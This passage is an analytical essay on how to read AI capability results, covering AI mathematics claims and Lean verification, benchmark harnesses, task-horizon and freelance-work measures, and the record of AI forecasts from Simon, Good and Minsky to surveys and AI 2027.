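In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved another of Erdős's questions, the unit distance conjecture, which, unlike the earlier case, was still open. The earlier Erdős episode therefore had not shown a lasting limit on what language models could do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had settled.

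Doubts about competition mathematics had already become outdated in the same way. In July 2025 the testing group MathArena gave publicly available models the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The best model earned about 13 of 42 points, too few for a bronze medal. Within days, the olympiad's own graders awarded 35 points, a gold-medal score, to an unreleased version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI claimed the same score for an unreleased model, but had arranged its own grading by former medallists. MathArena's result was accurate for the models it tested but did not reflect what the companies' unreleased models could do.

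FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is much harder. Mathematicians wrote its top level, Tier 4, to resemble research problems, each with a final answer that a computer can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model, reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

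These two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. The correction cannot explain the whole rise, because even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best early model had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would have been only 47%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. Models also get credit for a right answer whether or not they could have proved it.

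### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They concerned 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

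Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others. Specialists had read so few of the 722 papers that the three withdrawals, or 0.4%, are a poor estimate of the error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a computer-checked proof.

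The papers are slow to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not follow it. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others were more enthusiastic, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who said that the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

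By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest were still claims, though many of them are probably true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

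Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total. This would be an astonishing record on open questions, and no mathematician could match it. But someone with an open problem should still expect the model to fail, which is hard to guess from 722 successes.

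### What a Lean proof settles

Lean removes most of the doubt about whether an argument is valid, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the announced claim. Suppose someone announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the statement in the Lean file has "two odd numbers" instead of "two primes". Lean will accept the proof, since 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5 and so on, even though the announced claim hasn't been proved.

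Two disputes in 2026 involve this kind of mismatch. In September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so in this case the fault is probably in the written explanation.

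The other dispute is more damaging. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics of particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another prize problem. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript private. When the committee released the Lean code, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected that it proved only "weak existence". *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026) quotes the official description of the problem, which accepts weak existence only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Anyone can check this wording, and it supports Woit's main point. Woit is a combative critic and also accuses OpenAI of fraud, which the mathematics cannot settle. OpenAI also advertised a "completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles. In *The Shepherds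 Release the Flock*, Woit points out that the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

A result of 20 November 2026 avoids this problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the checks that volunteers made over the following day:

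- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check is the one that matters for Yang–Mills. Other people had written down the question before Alpöge answered it, so he could not have weakened it. His proof also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, so the claim is true even if OpenAI's own argument for it fails.

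The proof demonstrates a very high level of capability, but a professional mathematician worked with the model, so it does not measure what Claude could do alone. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians also disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full. Success in mathematics does not establish how well a model does elsewhere. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit machines unusually well because a computer can check each step and give the model immediate feedback on errors.

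### What a harness is, and how much it adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between requests. A surrounding program, called a harness, presents the task, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier exchange the model sees again. It may also supply tools such as a calculator or a web browser. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

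The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which players must work out the goal and rules by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long exchanges to fit its context window.

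| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with OpenAI's features and no extended reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Both numbers are correct. A customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's features will want to know the higher one, but someone comparing companies needs the lower one. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That was a mistake, because Sol had played in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

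Before Astra appeared, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that features missing from the standard harness had held down Sol's score. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the claim. A low score can misrepresent a model as badly as a high one, and in this case sceptics risked reading too much into Sol's.

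ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But they declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

### Longer tasks and more reliable ones

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how long a task a model can complete, which tests that report a single percentage leave out. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7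 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it was about an hour, and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

A simple formula that fits both points is

odds of success = 60/*t*

where *t* is the number of minutes that a person needs. At 60 minutes the odds are even. At 15 minutes they are four to one, which is 80%. If the same formula held for still shorter tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. That last figure is an extrapolation, but it explains why a headline about hour-long tasks and a user's daily irritation with the same model can both be justified.

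Time horizons have since grown fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that the horizon at a stricter 80% reliability doubles about every four months. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, but at that rate the following year's model would do at 80% reliability what its predecessor did at 50%, and possibly a good deal more.

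### Programmers, researchers and released software

METR also ran a trial, published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial is good evidence about those programmers and the tools of early 2025, and even stronger evidence that people misjudge how much a tool helps them.

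METR's earlier study is no longer good evidence about current tools. Its follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI saved time, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many programmers also left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

Research is a harder test because it includes deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two then-unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents' weakness was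 in judgement, which a benchmark with an answer key barely tests.

A similar gap appears between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Part of the gap may arise because coding is only some of the work behind a release. If it were a little over a third of that work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is harder to explain this way, and suggests that there was little demand for much of the additional software.

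### Paid projects and manual work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than any of these to Simon's "any work that a man can do", at least for work done at a computer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected real freelance projects, each with the client's brief and files and the work a professional delivered. The 240 projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis, took people more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 per project. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

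In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, about six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about 38 projects, by July 2026. Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. With only 240 projects, chance could move the newer score by nearly five points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise.

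The harness had also changed, however. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. The increase therefore reflects both better models and a better harness, so only part of it can be credited to the models themselves.

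In one failed project, the brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the three-dimensional model meant to underlie it was crude and misshapen. An automated judge would often miss this, because it would have to open the file in the right program and inspect it. When the Center for AI Safety tried such a judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Any test in which one AI system grades another's work therefore deserves suspicion, though the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order.

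Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose, so METR's horizons do not carry over to freelance work in general. Current agents finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a smoother pattern in more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. Over 60,000 assessments by experienced workers suggested broad and steady improvement, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The two findings are compatible because Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text.

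A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that machines could do freelancers' jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and written it down.

None of the projects requires manual work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, researchers set robots 50 long household tasks in a simulated home, and the winning system scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could put dishes in a sink, wipe up spills and make beds in real houses where they had not been trained, although they often made mistakes. No machine could do that in 1985, when the twenty years in Simon's prediction ended. Figure says that its humanoid robots loaded more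 than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about eleven months, but they were repeating a single task in an orderly place. The robots in these results were still far less reliable than a human cleaner tidying an unfamiliar house. The results are about a year old, and newer robots may do considerably better.

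## The record of AI forecasts, too early and too late

Other prominent researchers of Simon's day also predicted when machines would have human abilities. Most accounts of early AI optimism also quote Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser checked the original publications and found that some of these forecasts were more careful than their reputation suggests. A journalist may have invented the most extravagant one, which is attributed to Minsky.

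### Good, Minsky and *Life* magazine

Good had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" after which people would no longer need to work.

I. J. Good revised the date several times. In 1962 he argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that going from the lizard to a human baby would mostly take money, and that going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little more. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that a machine far surpassing humans at every intellectual activity would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give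 or take ten years.

| Good's forecast | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | 1994 | 24 |

All of these dates have passed, including 2004, the end of his last range. The 1959 forecast is harder to score than it looks, because Good made it conditional on somebody building such a brain within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on". If he meant a 60% chance, he can't have put the chance of an artificial brain by 1989 above 60%, so his error was much smaller than if he had been certain of it.

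In 1961 Minsky, who was 33 and lived until 2016, wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he predicted more confidently that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was 1997 at the latest. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess that year, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation.

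A much bolder forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up".

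There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach's *Life* article was about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But optimism on this scale was not unheard of. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Minsky said he had shared McCarthy's view that it would take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast, but Minsky's 1967 statement is enough to show that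 he expected success too early.

### A poll from 1972

A poll published by the British researcher Donald Michie is a better guide to what the field as a whole believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, lists their answers.

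| Time from 1972 | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% |

The answers add up to 63, so four of the 67 people surveyed apparently skipped this question. About 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. The median answer was 50 years, but the survey offered no option between 20 and 50, so someone who expected them in 35 years had to choose one of those. *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says that almost everyone expected a wait of more than twenty years. That is too strong, since more than a quarter chose 20 years or less.

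Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the answers could still prove correct. The 50-year date passed in 2022. No machine then had adult human-level intelligence in any ordinary sense, so 37 of the 63 answers (59%) were too early and 26 remain open.

The respondents were therefore too optimistic on balance, but much less so than the people who were quoted, such as Simon, Good and Minsky, who were not typical of their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains six public statements from before 1980, and all six predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for the collection. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

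### Is it always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 published forecasts. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 forecasts that he and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years after they were made, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). One proposed explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career.

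They found little support for another suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts put its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study is best known for its claim that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts, but this claim came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which roughly meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Good were each in both groups, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake,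 and Armstrong redid the comparison, grouping forecasters by their work.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts no longer look alike. Forecasts from futurists and people trying to build general AI cluster strongly around twenty years, while those from other AI researchers do so much less.

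Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 forecasts already proved wrong had much the same spread as the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980 three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that three others do the same in 1990 and three more in 2000. By the end of 2010, with no AI, six of the nine forecasts have failed:

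- all three of the 10-year forecasts;
- two of the 20-year forecasts;
- one of the 30-year forecasts.

Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but a third of all the forecasts, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed, because short forecasts fail sooner. If the failures have the same mix of forecast lengths as the whole collection, later forecasters must have differed from earlier ones.

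AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both put AI a similar number of years away. This suggests that forecasters learned little from the intervening decades, though it isn't necessarily irrational to keep saying "twenty years". Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put the date by which it is 50% likely to have arrived about 20 years away, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. If a year passes without AI or any reason to change the estimate, that date moves back by a year. The forecaster is at fault only for keeping the same estimate when there was reason to change it.

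Armstrong and Sotala's general point about expertise still holds despite the spreadsheet error. People become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone predicting human-level AI may wait a lifetime to find out. The timing of progress is also harder to predict when it depends on a new idea than when it depends on steady work. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, writing that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem because they know how hard it is to predict an insight.

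A further problem with these collections is that they come from a few small circles. AI Impacts cut the 95 forecasts to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three groups:

- 5 from the first AI scientists;
- 18 from futurists who knew one another largely through mailing lists in the 1990s;
- 23 from people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, questioned in 2011 and 2012.

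That leaves 19, although Muehlhauser counts 29 "other" forecasts, which would bring the total to 75. Only three of the forecasts date from between 1971 and 1992, too few to show whether the excitement of the 1980s led to bad predictions. The collection is also a small part of all such forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI had been made by 2018.

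### Which forecasts people record

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a future in which people and computers would think in partnership. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to be unable to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. This would leave perhaps 15 years for the partnership, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Licklider's essay was widely read, but perhaps because this remark is hard to ridicule, people rarely quote it as an AI forecast.

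AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones. People tend to state views that they think others don't share, and publishers prefer books about something alarming and near. A book's topic can also affect whether its author mentions a forecast. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will probably mention it, while the other five have no reason to. A researcher who collects forecasts from these books will get a median date in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is about 2050.

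People who compile forecasts can also add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be taken for a person in conversation. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a forecast but left out Kapor's.

Expert forecasts are also subject to selection bias, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts treats gaps like this as a rough upper limit on the bias, because general AI researchers may also know something that others do not. The difference between forecasts in public statements and in surveys of similar people is smaller, probably less than a decade. Biases of this size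 matter when choosing between 2040 and 2060, but they cannot account for the error in Simon's forecast, which has already missed by more than forty years.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from a set of case studies that experts are generally overconfident. They may be right, and other research on expert judgement supports them. But a prediction is more likely to become famous if it is spectacularly wrong, so a sample of famous predictions would contain many overconfident ones even if most experts had been cautious.

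### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts that were too late are just as easy to find, especially since 2012. After Deep Blue won at chess, many people expected computers to take far longer to win at the board game Go, because it has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed "maybe ten years" in an interview with *Wired*, though he said he did not like to make predictions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

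Hut was wrong by at least eighty years, which is a larger error than any of Simon's so far. But he was an outsider making a remark to a newspaper, so Coulom's miss of about eight years is more informative. Coulom knew the existing programs well but did not foresee that a different method would overtake them. Wang's algorithm had surprised Newell and Simon in much the same way in 1958.

Forecasters who were paid to be accurate made a similar mistake about MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. When the test appeared in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. That summer Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from a group of experienced forecasters. Their median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected a score of about 50% in 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022.

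Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad are another example. In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how suddenly progress would come, estimated the chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in a tournament that included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, with a median date of 2035. The AI specialists put it at 8.6%, with a median date of 2030. An AI system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

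A single event that forecasters gave a 2.3% chance is weak evidence against them, because such events should happen about one time in 43. But the tournament also included questions on MATH and two tests of knowledge and reading. On average across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the four mistakes are not independent. The forecasters also overestimated progress on some climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

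| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work | By 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least 46 years too early |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not by 2026 | At least 48 years too early |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | By about 1997 | Not by then | Too early |
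| Hut, 1997: computer beats people at Go | 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 80 years too late |
| Coulom, 2014: the same | About 2024 | 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| Hinton, 2016: networks outdo radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Hospitals mostly use them as aids | Too early |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MATH score | 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |
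| AI specialists, 2022: the same | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |

Most of the forecasts that were too early concern a whole job or intelligence in general, and all those that were too late concern a single game or test. This pattern may not mean that people overestimate progress on jobs and underestimate it on tests, because the two kinds of forecast also come mostly from different periods. The forecasts that were too late cluster in the years when neural networks were improving fastest. Simon's chess forecast was about a single game, yet it was thirty years too early. The table also leaves out forecasts of human-level AI that named a distant date, because nobody can yet say whether those are too late.

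### Surveys whose answers keep moving

Large surveys avoid some of the problems of quoted forecasts, because respondents don't need a striking opinion to take part. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. The combined forecast gave an even chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at about 2060. The survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 puts it at 2042.

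The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations. The first group gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while the second gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the two answers were 69 years apart, several times the change between any two surveys. Reporting only one of these dates can therefore give a misleading impression of how soon researchers expect machines to outperform people.

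Participants also forecast nearer, more specific milestones, which are easier to check. In the first survey of the series, in 2016, the median forecast was that AI would write a high-school history essay worthy of high marks by about 2026. ChatGPT could write passable essays by the end of 2022. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that participants gave at least even odds of AI reaching several other milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. The agent that got an app into Apple's store in 2026 suggests that the website milestone may also have come early, though building an app is a different task.

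On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, the median date for general AI moved decades earlier between 2020 and early 2025, a much larger shift than in the surveys. It has recently moved later again. Forecasters who update every week can respond quickly to new evidence, but they can also respond to the current mood, and we can't tell which they are doing from the median's movement.

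### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few people who make predictions about AI publish a list and then score it in public. Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published his list in January 2018 and has scored it every year since. His predictions cover self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. Most are dated "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

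In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up "pretty well" and that he was slightly too optimistic overall, although many people thought him gloomy in 2018. His assessment is fair for robots. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house no earlier than 2025, and he says that nobody has yet shown one.

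But Brooks's form of prediction makes it easier to score well. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the thing happens before 2028, so it is correct even if the thing never happens. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates arrived. Six were of the "no earlier than" kind, and he judged them all correct. One of them was that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The seventh was the only one with a deadline. He predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more than once a week, by 2026, and he was wrong.

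Some of his other marks depend on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. He got the timing right, and admits he was lucky with the year. But language models are deep learning, and he describes them in his own scorecard as built on the same kinds of network with many more layers, so on a strict reading the prediction is still open.

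Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the hardest to judge. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat in several cities, but Brooks does not regard this as the promised technology, because people in a control centre sometimes tell the cars what to do. He puts such cases in a separate category, "hemming and hawing". The distinction is reasonable, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. In his later post, however, Brooks agreed to count services with remote helpers for another prediction, about taxis in 50 cities. If the same rule applied to the 2032 prediction, he was at least six years too cautious.

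He also mentions a forecast he left off the list, an example of how even an honest public record omits predictions its author chose not to make. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin at about $13,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but decided he did not know enough about the subject.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

Brooks wrote single predictions with wide margins, whereas *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for such events, but some of them didn't expect the odds to reach 50% until later, so the title can suggest a firmer forecast than they made.

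AI 2027 projected that the best coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, by the middle of 2025. The best published scores that summer were about 75%. When its authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, they estimated that progress on the measurable items had run at about 65% of the projected pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were roughly on schedule.

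At 65% of the predicted pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, moving the story's climax to the middle of 2029. The forecast's numerical predictions were too early, but so far by months rather than decades. The forecasters graded themselves, which leaves room for generosity on predictions without numbers. The first year was also the easiest part of the story to get right, because it mostly extended existing trends. Machines that do research better than people come later in the story, so the grades for 2025 do not test that prediction.

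## How much weight past errors should carry

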